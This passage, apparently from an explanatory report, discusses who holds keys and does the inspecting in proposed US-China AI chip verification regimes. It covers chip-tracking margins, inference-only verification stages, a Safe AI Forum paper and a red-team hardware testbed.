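| Firmware signer for the taps | Circuits that nobody can reprogram | Designers, and technicians who replace faulty taps |
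| Vendor staff behind the chips that re-run work | Withholding the claimed result | Builders of the small trusted computer |
| Attestation-key holder, for claims about which model answered | FlashProve | People who record commitments and audit the code |
| Holder of the Verifier's licence key | Licences that the Verifier sees but can't refuse | Officials who decide how to respond |
| Inspector, installer or guard | None of these designs | – |

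Cankaya relies on the last group more than most designers do. Guards or sensors would watch the equipment continuously, because seals and hardware keys can't be the only defence against a capable state.

### The 2026 plans for the United States and China

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says the regime would track 98.5 per cent of AI chips through audited "whitesites" and that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

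Even a register that tracked 98.5 per cent of ten million chips would miss 150,000. Whoever kept the register or audited the sites could hide a large cluster within that margin. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training. It would also rely on tracking chips. For both plans, honest counting may therefore matter at least as much as the custody of keys.

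Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that AI 2040 would first verify that data centres do only inference, and later allow verified training. Lui warns against staking most technical and political effort on the first stage. The second stage would also need different staff, because inspectors could no longer treat all training as a violation, and somebody would have to judge whether a particular run stays within its limits.

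*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper published on 24 November, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Oversight would presumably depend on inspectors and auditors, proofs on the programmers who check them, and infrastructure on equipment engineers. Relying on different people would be an advantage, unless each government put one office in charge of all three approaches. The paper's abstract does not specify who would hold keys or employ inspectors, and leaves practical arrangements to further research, testing and talks with the authorities and industry.

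Cankaya is unusually open about such gaps. The working paper treats the secure setup of the system as out of scope and leaves open how to install taps safely and where the "verifier" would be. Its one staffing rule allows the Prover to require that inspection teams consist of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. This would make it harder for one agency to recruit a whole team, but it would not help if the team sent all its findings home through one head of mission.

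Some of the testing has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a firm building its own pilot system, describes a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing. A government-funded *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find weaknesses, has authority over the test plan, so the equipment's makers can't choose easy tests. The team also publishes its results, including the negative ones. A treaty would need at least one such team from each side, because a government that paid for the only team could learn of a flaw before its rival did.
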